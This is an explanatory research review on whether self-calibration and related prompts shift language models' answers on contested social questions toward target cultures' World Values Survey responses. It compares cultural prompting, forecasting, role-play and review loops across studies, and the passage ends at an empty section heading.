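# Self-Calibration Prompting for Cultural Alignment: Whether Asking a Model to Check Its Own Values Changes Its Answers on Contested Social Questions

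## Contested social questions, default answers and two kinds of prompt

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. People ask them questions of value as well as fact, such as whether to leave a marriage, how to respond to a son who has come out as gay, or how far to obey one's parents. Many of these are contested social questions, which are questions of value on which populations, or groups within one population, disagree widely. A model's default answer is the one it gives when the prompt names no culture and doesn't ask the model to check its own values. On contested questions, default answers tend to resemble the opinions of a few Western countries, which makes them a poor fit for a product used worldwide.

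Further training on material from another culture can change a model's default answers. Few organisations have the resources for it, as Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) point out in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, but anyone can change a prompt. The simplest method is cultural prompting, which only names a country or identity. Two kinds of prompt go further. A self-calibration prompt has the model examine an answer or value it has stated, compare it with a target and revise it if needed. A self-guidance prompt has the model write out norms or examples for the target culture before it answers, or work from norms that someone else has written. The target culture is the population whose recorded answers or norms the output should match, usually a country. Neither label refers to a standard protocol, and studies differ a good deal in what they have the model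 do.

### One question, asked four ways

In the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in many countries, respondents rate divorce from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogues the raw counts. For Iraq, IHSN's *Justifiable* (2023) lists 1,200 respondents, of whom 26% chose 1 and about 2% chose 10. For the Netherlands, IHSN's *Justifiable* page lists 1,919 people who gave a number, of whom 47% chose 10 and fewer than 2% chose 1. The average rating is 3.8 in Iraq and 8.2 in the Netherlands. These counts are unweighted, so the true national figures would differ somewhat, but not by enough to close the gap.

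Here are four ways to ask a model the question, with Iraq as the target culture. The wordings are illustrations and do not come from any study.

| Kind of prompt | Illustrative wording | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Default | How justifiable is divorce, from 1 (never) to 10 (always)? Reply with a number. | Nothing |
| Cultural prompting | You are an average person who was born in Iraq and lives there. How justifiable is divorce, from 1 to 10? | A target |
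| Self-calibration | (After a first answer) Compare your number with the view most people in Iraq hold. If the two differ, revise your number. | A target, through the word "Iraq"; the check adds nothing from outside the model |
| Self-guidance | Write down the main norms about divorce in Iraq. Then use them to answer as an average person there would, from 1 to 10. | A target; facts too, if someone else supplies the norms |

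A prompt that names only a country specifies whose views to match, so the model has to rely on its training for what those people think. Studies word this prompt differently. Tao and colleagues told the model that it was an average human being born and living in the country. Pourdavood (2026), in *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, instead had the user open by saying where they were writing from. A model might reasonably treat the two versions differently, since the first calls for impersonating someone from the country and the second for advising a foreigner.

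A self-check gives the model no new information except the name of the country, which cultural prompting also supplies. It can therefore help only where the first answer left relevant knowledge unused. If the model's picture of Iraqi opinion is wrong, it will check its answer against that wrong picture. A check that mentions only "cultural bias" in general, without naming a country, gives the model a reason to change its answer without indicating in which direction.

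Norms that the model writes for itself come from knowledge it already has. They may still help, because a language model generates each piece of its answer from all the text before it, which now includes the norms. Norms from outside can add both facts and errors. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), a study of generated cultural norms, puts a notice above the norms it retrieves, which states that they may be incomplete or wrong and that the model should use them only when relevant. For passages that a search finds by shared words alone, the notice states that they may describe a different country. The opposite danger is that the supplied material includes the survey result, which the model can simply copy.

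### Other meanings of "calibration"

In most research on language models, a model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Self-calibration in that sense is the model's estimate of how likely it is to be right, which requires questions with correct answers. There is no answer key for whether divorce is justifiable, only a record of what a given population said. A model could be very good at flagging its own factual mistakes while its stance on divorce stayed the same, so results about that ability are not evidence about cultural alignment.

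Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, use "calibration" in yet another sense. Simulated survey answers vary much less than human ones, so they adjust the probabilities the model assigns to each option to bring the spread closer to the human one while keeping the average fixed. The researchers do this arithmetic on the model's output, without having the model check its own answers.

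### The World Values Survey and its map

The WVS began in 1981. *Synthetic social data* (2025) reports seven completed waves, the latest with a target of at least 1,000 adult respondents in each country. That wave has 259 questions, according to *Aligned but Flattened* (2026), and respondents answer in their native or dominant regional language. Tao and colleagues report that the survey covers 120 countries and territories with over 90% of the world's population. Divorce is in a block of 19 items that use the same "justifiable" scale, as are abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty.

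Many researchers compare whole societies using a map devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. Its vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) explains this axis as how important religious doctrine is in a society. Societies at the secular end also tend to put less weight on authority and to accept divorce more readily. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy and tolerance of diversity.

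Ten survey measures determine a society's place on the map. They cover happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, petition signing, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion and national pride, plus two indices, one of post-materialist priorities and one of autonomy. Researchers put the answers on a common scale and apply principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of answers along which respondents differ most. The top two combinations become the axes. Researchers place a model on the map by giving it the same ten questions and applying the same formula to its answers.

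Tao and colleagues calculate that the map's two axes capture only 39% of the variation in the ten answers, so the map leaves out much of the disagreement. Divorce is not one of the ten questions, so a prompt could lower a model's answer on it from 8 to 4 without changing the model's place on the map.

The World Values Survey also describes the drift of richer and better-educated populations toward secular, self-expressive values as moral progress. Cultural alignment means only how closely a model's answers match those of the target culture, by a stated measure. A model that answers for Iraq as a Dane would is therefore badly aligned, whatever one thinks of Danish values.

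### Two measures of closeness

The first measure is the straight-line distance between two points on the map:

d = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)

Suppose a model's default answers put it at (3, 1) and the target country is at (−1, −2). The gaps are 4 and 3, so the distance is 5. One prompt shifts the model two units to the left, to (1, 1), which improves its alignment by cutting the distance to 3.6. Another prompt shifts it the same amount upward, to (3, 3), which worsens its alignment by raising the distance to 6.4.

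Tao and colleagues found that the default answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, were 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. Later studies, such as *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), use the same ten items and the same distance measure, which makes results easier to compare. The measurements are unstable, though. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) shifted one model by 2.4 units by changing only the tone of the instructions.

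A point on a map is an average, and averages hide how answers spread. The second measure compares the full distributions, meaning the share of answers at each option. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Take the two distributions P and Q and form their midpoint M by averaging the shares option by option. Then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ pₖ log₂(pₖ / mₖ)

The sum runs over the answer options. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly M describes P. With logarithms to base 2, the result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common.

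Pourdavood, for example, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 the divorce question five times and got 10, 7, 7, 7 and 10. The average, 8.2, is the same as the raw Dutch average, but the distributions differ. The model gave 7 in 60% of its answers and 10 in the rest, whereas only 9% of the Dutch respondents chose 7 and more than two-fifths chose something other than 7 or 10. The two KL terms are 0.42 for the model and 0.31 for the Dutch, giving a divergence of 0.37. The model's divergence from the Iraqi answers is 0.81. By comparison, the Dutch distribution diverges by just 0.03 from the counts for neighbouring Germany on IHSN's *Justifiable* page.

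Five answers are far too few to estimate a distribution, and divorce was the least stable item in Pourdavood's set. Still, the arithmetic shows how a model can match a population's average but miss the variety of opinion within it, which is called flattening. The choice of measure seems to matter less for ranking countries by similarity. Across the whole questionnaire, Pourdavood's ranking by Jensen-Shannon divergence agreed closely with a ranking by correlation of average answers (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement).

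### Where default answers lie

Tao and colleagues found five generations of GPT models nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and Pourdavood found Claude more permissive or tolerant than any surveyed country on many items. Models developed outside America show a similar pattern. Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map, and the other ten all fell in the self-expression half of its horizontal axis. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave the 19 "justifiable" items to ten American and ten Chinese models, and both groups answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. "Western" is still a loose label, because Nguyen and Ahmad's ten models are scattered along the vertical axis, and Abels and colleagues found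 that a newer Google model, Gemma 4, fell among the Catholic countries of Europe. All these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

It is less clear why defaults lie there. One possible cause is the training text, since so much of it is in English. Another is the later tuning, in which developers adjust a model toward answers that human raters prefer or that fit written principles. Tao and colleagues suspected both. They noted that GPT-3.5-turbo, which had been trained on human feedback, gave markedly more secular answers than GPT-3, which had not. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the earlier literature as giving tuning a decisive role. But tuning affects models differently. *Whose Norms?* (2026) compared models before and after tuning, and found that Meta's Llama became more likely to put personal preference ahead of cultural norms, while DeepSeek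 and Mistral models became more likely to follow the norms. Nguyen and Ahmad object to the whole line of explanation, arguing that a model's apparent position depends at least as much on the survey instrument as on the training data. Developers disclose too little about either stage of training for outsiders to settle the question.

The answer would affect whether self-calibration can work. If a model gives Dutch answers for Iraq because it has little information about Iraq, only outside facts will help. But a check might help if the model has fairly good information about Iraqi opinion and tuning has made it default to another answer.

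### What a self-check would have to do

An answer to a contested question has a position, such as its place on the 1 to 10 scale, and a tone, which includes how direct it is, how much it hedges and whether it acknowledges other views. If a model's advice on divorce amounts to an 8, and after a check it gives the same advice with a sentence about the feelings of Iraqi families, only the tone has changed. A test of any self-calibration prompt should first establish whether the position changes, and then whether it moves toward the target, since a revision from 8 to 10 is also a change.

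It is harder to show that the check has an effect beyond that of naming the country. A self-calibration prompt that names Iraq already contains a cultural prompt, so if the two produce the same shift, the name explains it. A fair trial would therefore compare the check with plain cultural prompting as well as with the default answer. It would also include a control prompt that asks the model to reconsider without mentioning culture or values, since any second attempt might be enough to change the number.

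## Naming the target culture in the prompt

Cultural prompting, which names the target country in the prompt, is the baseline that a self-check has to beat. For some countries, it can move a model's answers most of the way to the target, which makes it difficult to improve on, but for others it makes alignment worse. The result also depends on whether the prompt asks the model to impersonate someone from the country or predict how people there would answer, and few researchers compared the two before 2026.

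### Five GPT models on the cultural map

Tao and colleagues tested cultural prompting in English on five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 (2020) to GPT-4o (2024), using the ten questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. Their default prompt described the respondent only as an average human being, and their cultural prompt added one of 107 countries and territories.

To even out the effects of wording, the researchers wrote ten versions of each prompt, replacing "average human being" with phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen". They averaged the ten resulting points on the map and measured the distance from that average to the country's own point. They tested GPT-3 with only one version because OpenAI discontinued the model before they added the others.

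| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Share of countries with better alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 78% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71% |

Naming the country reduced the average distance by 35% to 39% for the three newest models. The share of countries that improved is a poor measure of improvement by itself, because it was almost as high for GPT-3 as for GPT-4-turbo, even though GPT-3's average distance fell by only 12%. Even GPT-4o's remaining distance of 1.57 is large, roughly the distance between its default answers and Uruguay's.

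The effect of naming the culture varied widely by country. Naming Jordan cut GPT-4o's distance from 4.10 to 0.36, while naming Finland raised it from 0.20 to 2.43. Luxembourg, Andorra and Switzerland also went from very close to more than two units away. Countries that started far away did not always improve, and Taiwan's distance rose from 2.40 to 3.94.

These distances put bounds on how far naming a country moved GPT-4o's answers. Its default point was 0.20 from Finland and its "Finnish" point was 2.43 away, so naming Finland moved the answers by at least 2.23. By the same reasoning, naming Jordan moved them by at most 4.46. The default answers needed almost no correction for Finland and a large one for Jordan, yet naming Finland moved them at least half as far as naming Jordan. Naming a country seems to have prompted GPT-4o to answer differently, whether or not its default answers already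 fitted.

Distance alone also doesn't show whether a model's answers moved in the right direction. They can move toward a country's answers, overshoot, and end up farther away than they started. *Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis on eight models and eight countries, reports that shorter distances and correct directions did not always occur together. It also reports that giving a person's name, which only hints at a culture, steered models less reliably than naming a country.

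### Newer models and other questions

Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1, with a questionnaire by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. Its 24 questions yield scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. They collected 50 sets of answers from each model with no country named, and 50 more for each of six countries. They added up the gaps between the model's six scores and the country's published ones.

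Naming the country reduced the total gap for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total across the six countries fell from 1,037 points to 792. GPT-5 also improved overall, though its gap with the United States, its closest match by default, barely changed (87 to 83). Meta's Llama 3.1 moved away from the target for five of the six countries. When told to answer for France, all eight models came closer to the United States than to France. GPT-5, for example, was 159 points from France and 75 from the United States.

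Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) point out in *LLMs and Cultural Values* that Hofstede's published country scores include an unreported constant for each dimension, so nobody can compare a model's absolute scores with them. Luther and Brown calculated these distances using constants that put the midpoint of each dimension at 50. Different constants would shift every model's score on a dimension by the same amount and could change which country each model is closest to. The French result is therefore less certain than the agreement among eight models suggests. Hofstede's questions are also mostly about topics such as bosses, job security and free time, so the results provide little evidence about models' answers on abortion or divorce.

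Rigouts Terryn and Bulté avoided the problem by using correlations, which a constant does not affect. They combined Hofstede's 24 questions with 39 from the World Values Survey and gave all 63 to ten models from American, European and Chinese developers, in 11 languages, each paired with one country. The models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The main comparison was between three prompts:

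- one in the local language that called for the perspective of "a human"
- one in the local language that called for the perspective of, say, a Dutch person
- one in English that called for the same national perspective

The first measure was whether, on each survey question, the countries whose people gave higher ratings also got higher ratings from the models. On the World Values Survey questions, the average correlation was 0.23 when the prompt used the local language without naming a nationality, 0.38 when it used the local language and named one, and 0.44 when it named one in English. Naming the culture did more than writing in its language, and on this measure naming it in English worked better than doing both. On a second measure, which compared a country's whole profile of answers with the model's, the two prompts that named a nationality scored about the same (0.57 and 0.55).

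The second measure also showed that the models' answers leaned strongly toward those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, four of the 11 countries. When the English prompt called for an Indian perspective, the answers correlated at 0.20 with those of Indians and 0.72 with those of Americans. Only the Arab perspective consistently overcame this tendency, and it did so imprecisely. Those answers matched Iranians (0.67) and Turks (0.62) better than Egyptians (0.48), though the comparison is not exact because the survey omitted four of the more divisive questions in Egypt. Abels and colleagues likewise describe the effect of national prompts in earlier research as real but partial.

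A correlation shows whether answers rise and fall together, but it can be high even when every model answer is too permissive. The ratings themselves are more informative, so the table gives their averages on the survey's 1 to 10 scale, with people first and models second. The model averages pool all three prompts, including the one that named no nationality, so they probably understate the effect of naming the culture.

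| Country | Divorce | Homosexuality | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 8.2 / 6.9 | 9.0 / 10.0 | 7.6 / 6.6 |
| United States | 6.6 / 7.0 | 6.5 / 9.9 | 5.1 / 5.8 |
| China | 3.8 / 6.9 | 2.3 / 8.4 | 2.4 / 5.8 |
| India | 3.1 / 5.9 | 2.7 / 8.2 | 2.8 / 5.4 |
| Iran | 3.7 / 6.1 | 1.6 / 7.8 | 2.7 / 5.3 |

On divorce, the models understated the differences between countries. Human averages across the 11 countries spanned about five points, while the models' averages spanned less than one and a half. The models were therefore too permissive for Iran and too strict for the Netherlands. On homosexuality, they were too permissive for every country with survey data. An instruction to be "less Western" might reduce that error, but it would make the models' answers on divorce even stricter for the Netherlands.

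National prompts also produced some caricatures. One question began by asking respondents to think of an ideal job, and Google's Gemini, answering as a Dutch person, described leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Llama opened several of its "Russian" answers with the word "Comrade". These details do not affect a numerical rating, but they suggest that a model may draw on stereotypes of a country as well as knowledge of its people.

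### Searching for better wording

Some of the remaining error could come from clumsy prompts, since researchers had written them all by hand. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Michalak and colleagues tested this possibility with DSPy, software that tunes a prompt's wording against a score. One model proposes candidate instructions, the model under test answers the ten map questions with each candidate, and the software keeps whichever brings the answers closest to the human data. The team tuned the prompts on 80% of the countries and measured distance on the other 20%, then rotated the groups until every country had been in the test group.

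The experiments used five open-weight models, with "You are a citizen of" followed by the country's name as the hand-written baseline. That sentence alone reduced the average distance for all five models, and the best search method reduced it further for four of them.

| Model | No country named | Hand-written prompt | Best search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
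| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The search method mattered a great deal. Eren and colleagues tested five models with two search algorithms, running each algorithm with both a large and a small model proposing the instructions, for a total of 20 combinations. The optimised prompt beat the hand-written one in only eight of them, four of which involved Llama 4. For Llama 3.3, no optimised prompt matched the hand-written one.

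These results complicate any comparison with a self-check. A self-check tested on Llama 4 against the plain sentence alone could have easily outperformed it just because that sentence suits Llama 4 badly. The researchers also tuned and tested the optimised prompts on the same ten questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether those prompts would improve answers to other questions, such as the one about divorce.

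### Forecasts, role-play and advice

A prompt can tell the model to speak as a Jordanian ("You are a citizen of Jordan"), ask it what a Jordanian would say, or tell it that the person asking is Jordanian. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared these framings in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

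They took 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 pairings of a language with a country, such as Arabic with Jordan and English with Kenya. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B each received every question in four versions, for 21,008 responses in all. One version only used the local language. The other three added a sentence, which in English ran as follows:

- **Personalisation:** "I am from Jordan."
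- **Role-play:** "Answer as if you are from Jordan."
- **Forecast:** "How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"

The researchers scored each version by how much it reduced the gap between the model's answers and the human answers. On a question with an ordered scale, the gap is the average distance between the model's answer and the respondents' answers, divided by the scale's length. Suppose everyone in a country rates divorce at 3. On a scale with nine steps, a default answer of 8 is five steps away, so the gap is 0.56. If the prompt brings the answer down to 4, the gap falls to 0.11, and the score is the reduction, about 0.44. A negative score means the prompt moved the answer further from the population's answers.

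Disagreement within a population limits how high a prompt can score. If half a country chose 1 and half chose 10, every answer would have a gap of 0.5, and no prompt could score above zero. The model also gave only one answer per question and prompt, so the score cannot show whether the model captures the spread of opinion.

| Model | Language only | Personalisation | Role-play | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
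| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting scored best for three of the four models. It beat role-play in all 13 pairings of language and country for GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and in 11 for Qwen. The gains were modest. Forecasting reduced GPT-5.4's average gap by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270, while role-play reduced it by about a tenth. For Claude, the three framings that mentioned a country scored almost the same. Its forecasts moved farther from its default answers than its personalised answers did, but they were no better aligned. A large shift is weak evidence of alignment anyway, since irrelevant changes to a prompt can also move a model's answers.

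Two details of the method affect how far to trust the ranking. Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecast questions and refused most often in Arabic, so its top score is based on an incomplete set of answers. Every prompt, including the forecast, also ended by telling the model to choose the option closest to "your view" if it was unsure. This conflicts with asking the model to predict someone else's view and may have lowered the forecast scores.

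The benefit was largest where the population differed most from the default. Jordan had the highest forecast score for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Qwen, and Egypt, India and China also ranked high. For Britain, Canada and the United States, GPT-5.4 gained no more than 0.025 and Qwen got worse. Tao and colleagues found a similar contrast between Jordan and Finland. Models seem to handle large, well-known differences between countries better than small ones.

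Scores also varied by subject. GPT-5.4's forecasts scored 0.187 on religion and science and 0.076 on morality and worldview. Qwen scored 0.090 on gender and equality, its second-best category, but slightly below zero on democracy and on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high institutional trust that Chinese respondents report. Naming a country therefore seems to work better for several contested questions, such as those about religion and gender roles, than for questions about government.

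Models built for a particular language did no better overall. Jais-2-8B, an Arabic model, scored −0.022 when forecasting for the three Arab countries, while the four larger models scored between 0.036 and 0.121. Jais-2-8B is much smaller, however, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of local training.

Forecasting, role-play and personalisation test different things. A forecast tests what a model knows about a population. Surveys record how Jordanians rate divorce, so a bad forecast is a factual error. Role-play requires the same knowledge, but the model must also stay in the role, and its default views may show through. A user who says "I am from Jordan" has requested neither a forecast nor role-play. Wedgwood and colleagues note that one might reasonably expect the answer to stay the same, since the user has not asked the model to adapt it. A low personalisation score is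 a failure only if the model should agree with the user's compatriots.

Most of the earlier evidence comes from role-play, so it probably understates what models know about other populations. Newer prompts sometimes combine role-play with forecasting. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) uses one prompt in which the model answers from the perspective of values "widely shared" in the target culture, while avoiding stereotypes, and another in which it simulates a single respondent with a given demographic profile. The first is close to a forecast of majority opinion, so it has no clear answer where a country is evenly split.

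Comparing forecasts with role-play also helps show where a self-check could improve answers. GPT-5.4's forecasts gained more than twice as much as its role-play, which suggests that it has information it does not use when it answers as a Jordanian. A self-check might bring that information into its answers. Claude showed no such difference on this measure, so a self-check may have less unused information to recover.

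A model can forecast a culture's answers accurately without changing its own. For example, it can correctly predict that most Iraqis would rate divorce low and still answer 8 when asked for its own rating. A self-calibration prompt that names Iraq in effect combines a forecast with an instruction to adopt the result. If such a prompt beats role-play, the forecast could be the reason, so a fair test would also have to include a prompt that requests only the forecast.

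## Asking the model to review and revise its answer

A review step is an easy way to try to bring in information about a population that a model has learned but leaves out of its role-play. The usual version is a loop of three prompts in which the model answers, critiques its answer, and then gives a final answer after rereading both.

In a hypothetical loop with Iraq as the target culture, the model first rates divorce at 7. The second prompt asks it to compare that rating with the view most Iraqis hold, and it writes that many of them disapprove of divorce on religious or family grounds. The third prompt asks for a final rating, and the model lowers its answer to 4, close to the raw Iraqi average of 3.8. But if the first answer had been 4, the same critique might have pushed it down to 1, which would have made the alignment worse.

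### Repaired answers and spoiled answers

On questions with correct answers, it is easy to work out what a review is worth. It gains the wrong answers it repairs and loses the right answers it spoils:

change in accuracy = (repaired − spoiled) / total

A switch from one wrong answer to another has no effect.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, counted how many answers GPT-4o corrected and how many it spoiled when it reviewed its own work. They gave academic multiple-choice questions to five copies of the model and kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave 5,200 answers. Each copy then reconsidered its own answer without seeing the others. At first, 1,918 answers (36.9%) were right. The review corrected 727 wrong answers and spoiled 452 right ones, a net gain of 275 that raised accuracy by 5.3 points to 42.2%. Another 744 answers changed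 from one wrong option to another.

It would be natural to conclude that GPT-4o could recognise its mistakes, but the rates suggest otherwise. It repaired 22.2% of its wrong answers and spoiled 23.6% of its right ones, so it was no better at correcting errors than at introducing them. Accuracy rose because there were more wrong answers to begin with. If a is the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers repaired and s the share of right answers spoiled, then

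change in accuracy = (1 − a)r − as

With GPT-4o's rates, the review leaves accuracy unchanged when about 48% of the first answers are right. If 80% were right, it would lower accuracy by about 14 percentage points. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because a model is less likely to abandon a right answer to an easy question.

Older tests with ChatGPT fit this pattern. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model reflected on several of its own candidate answers at once. Reflection improved its score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and lowered it on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different articles. Reflection made results worse more often when the first answers were reliably right, and it helped on harder questions.

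The same reasoning suggests that a cultural self-check should improve answers for some countries and worsen them for others. GPT-4o's default answers were far from Jordan on the cultural map and very close to Finland. Revising them to fit Jordan could therefore improve them a lot, but revising them to fit Finland could do little except make them worse, because they already fit. An average over many countries would partly hide both effects.

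A review can also change answers for reasons unrelated to its content. Hao and colleagues showed the model a fixed earlier answer to each of 198 difficult science questions and had it answer again. It changed 8.8% of the answers when simply told to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly told to reconsider. Neither prompt contained any new information. Models also differ greatly in how often they change their answers. On the academic questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers on review and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. A cultural check therefore needs to be compared with a neutral review by the same model.

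For contested questions, the nearest equivalent of a repair is a revision that brings an answer closer to the target population's. The size of each revision matters as well as the number of repairs. If a review moves three answers one point each closer to the Iraqi averages and a fourth answer four points farther away, it has repaired three answers and spoiled only one, but the total distance from the averages has grown by one point.

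### Etiquette questions with the norm supplied

The most thorough test of self-review on cultural material is about etiquette. *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) used about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries. The stories come from the NormAd-ETI benchmark, which pairs each one with a one-sentence norm. The model had to judge whether a character's behaviour was socially acceptable in the country, answering yes, no or neither. "Neither" was correct when the story neither followed nor broke the norm.

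The researchers tested seven open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They compared three conditions:

- The prompt named the country and gave the story.
- The prompt also supplied the norm and described it as "always accurate".
- The model received the norm and went through a review loop. It answered with a brief explanation, wrote feedback on its answer in under three sentences, and then made a final decision in light of that feedback.

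In the last condition, the model therefore checks its answer against a norm from the benchmark rather than writing its own. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the gain over the previous column in percentage points.

| Model | Country only | With the norm | With the norm and a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 49.5 | 63.7 (+14.2) | 65.7 (+2.0) |
| Gemma 2 | 50.7 | 68.9 (+18.2) | 72.5 (+3.6) |
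| EXAONE 3 | 42.8 | 63.5 (+20.7) | 64.3 (+0.8) |
| Yi 1.5 | 51.0 | 70.7 (+19.7) | 71.5 (+0.8) |
| InternLM 2.5 | 47.0 | 67.8 (+20.8) | 70.7 (+2.9) |
| Aya 23 | 49.4 | 65.8 (+16.4) | 68.1 (+2.3) |
| SeaLLM 3 | 49.5 | 68.1 (+18.6) | 69.3 (+1.2) |
| Average | 48.6 | 66.9 (+18.4) | 68.9 (+1.9) |

Supplying the norm helped nearly ten times as much as the review did. Ki and colleagues give the gains as relative percentages, which look larger than gains in percentage points. For example, they list Llama 3's improvement from 49.5% to 63.7% as 28.7%. For comparison, answering "yes" to every story would have scored 35.8%.

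Even the two-point gain may not be entirely due to the review. The loop began by asking the model to explain its answer, whereas the plain prompt asked only for a label, and writing an explanation can itself change an answer. A separate analysis avoids this problem by comparing the first and final decisions within the loop, where accuracy rose from 62.5% to 65.3%. The models corrected more wrong answers than they introduced. Both accuracy figures are lower than those in the main results, though the gain is similar.

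The norm also produced most of the reduction in accuracy gaps between cultures. Ki and colleagues divided the accuracy for each cultural group by the accuracy for English-speaking countries, so a ratio of 1 means equal accuracy. For African and Islamic countries, the ratio rose from 0.82 to 0.94 with the norm and to 0.95 with the review. For the Confucian group, the review lowered it slightly, from 0.97 to 0.96.

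This task is much easier than answering a contested question. Given the norm, the model mostly needs to decide whether a story matches it, and a review gives it a chance to reread both. A question about divorce in Iraq doesn't come with a stated norm, and no single sentence could describe the range of opinion there. Every test of the review also included the norm, so the results don't show whether a review helps when the model has to rely on its own knowledge of a country.

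### Contested questions without a target culture

There seems to be no published test in which a model compares its World Values Survey answers with the views of a named country and then revises them. The closest experiment used contested questions but no target culture. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) wrote a questionnaire on 20 topics, such as abortion, women's rights, LGBTQ+ inclusion and religion, and gave it to ten models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek 3 and Llama 3.3.

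Each model answered in three ways: by choosing an option directly, by choosing one after writing out its reasoning, and by rereading its earlier reasoning and answer, reflecting on them, and answering again. The last prompt is effectively a neutral request to reconsider, since it mentions no culture and does not tell the model which way to change its answer.

The researchers scored "neutral" as 0, "agree" or "disagree" as 0.5 in one direction or the other, and the "strongly" options as 1. A model's strength of opinion is the average of these scores, ignoring direction. They also measured how consistent its views were within a topic and how reliably it gave the same answer when they repeated a question five times. The averages across the ten models are as follows.

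| Measure, from 0 to 1 | Direct | After reasoning | After review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of opinion | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Consistency within a topic | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Reliability across repeats | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

Compared with reasoning alone, the review lowered strength of opinion in eight of the ten models, but never by more than 0.03. A net shift of one step in about 6% of answers, such as from "agree" to "neutral", would produce a change of that size. Writing out reasoning had a much larger effect on some models, raising GPT-4o's strength of opinion from 0.45 to 0.64. The review then lowered it only to 0.62. Reliability after the review was lower than for direct answers in nine models, so the extra steps added some randomness.

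These measures miss a switch from "agree" to "disagree", which leaves the strength of opinion unchanged, and none of them compares the answers with those of a real population. Still, the experiment gives little reason to expect that asking models to review their answers will make them much more neutral on contested questions.

Newer models also tend to keep their positions, even when another model argues against them. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models debate 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection drawn partly from the World Values Survey. The models included three versions of GPT-5.6. Each model first answered alone, then replied to the others' arguments, restating its choice at every turn. On its last turn, a model still chose its original answer in 92% to 97% of comparisons, depending on the make-up of the group.

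Qian also measured the probability that two open-weight models assigned to each option. Once a model had stated its answer, the probability of that option stayed close to 100% and moved by at most three percentage points after an objection. These probabilities measure only the model's output, and examining what happens inside the model requires hidden-state studies. One of the two models, Qwen3.8-27B, did agree less strongly with its reasons after an objection. Its most likely rating of its own earlier statement dropped from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases.

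Neither experiment gave the models a culture to move toward, so they don't test a self-calibration prompt and are more useful as a baseline. If a check that names Iraq moved a model's rating of divorce from 8 to 4, these results would make it less likely that simply asking for a second attempt would have done the same, but the country's name alone could still explain the change.

### Finding a partisan answer without rewriting it

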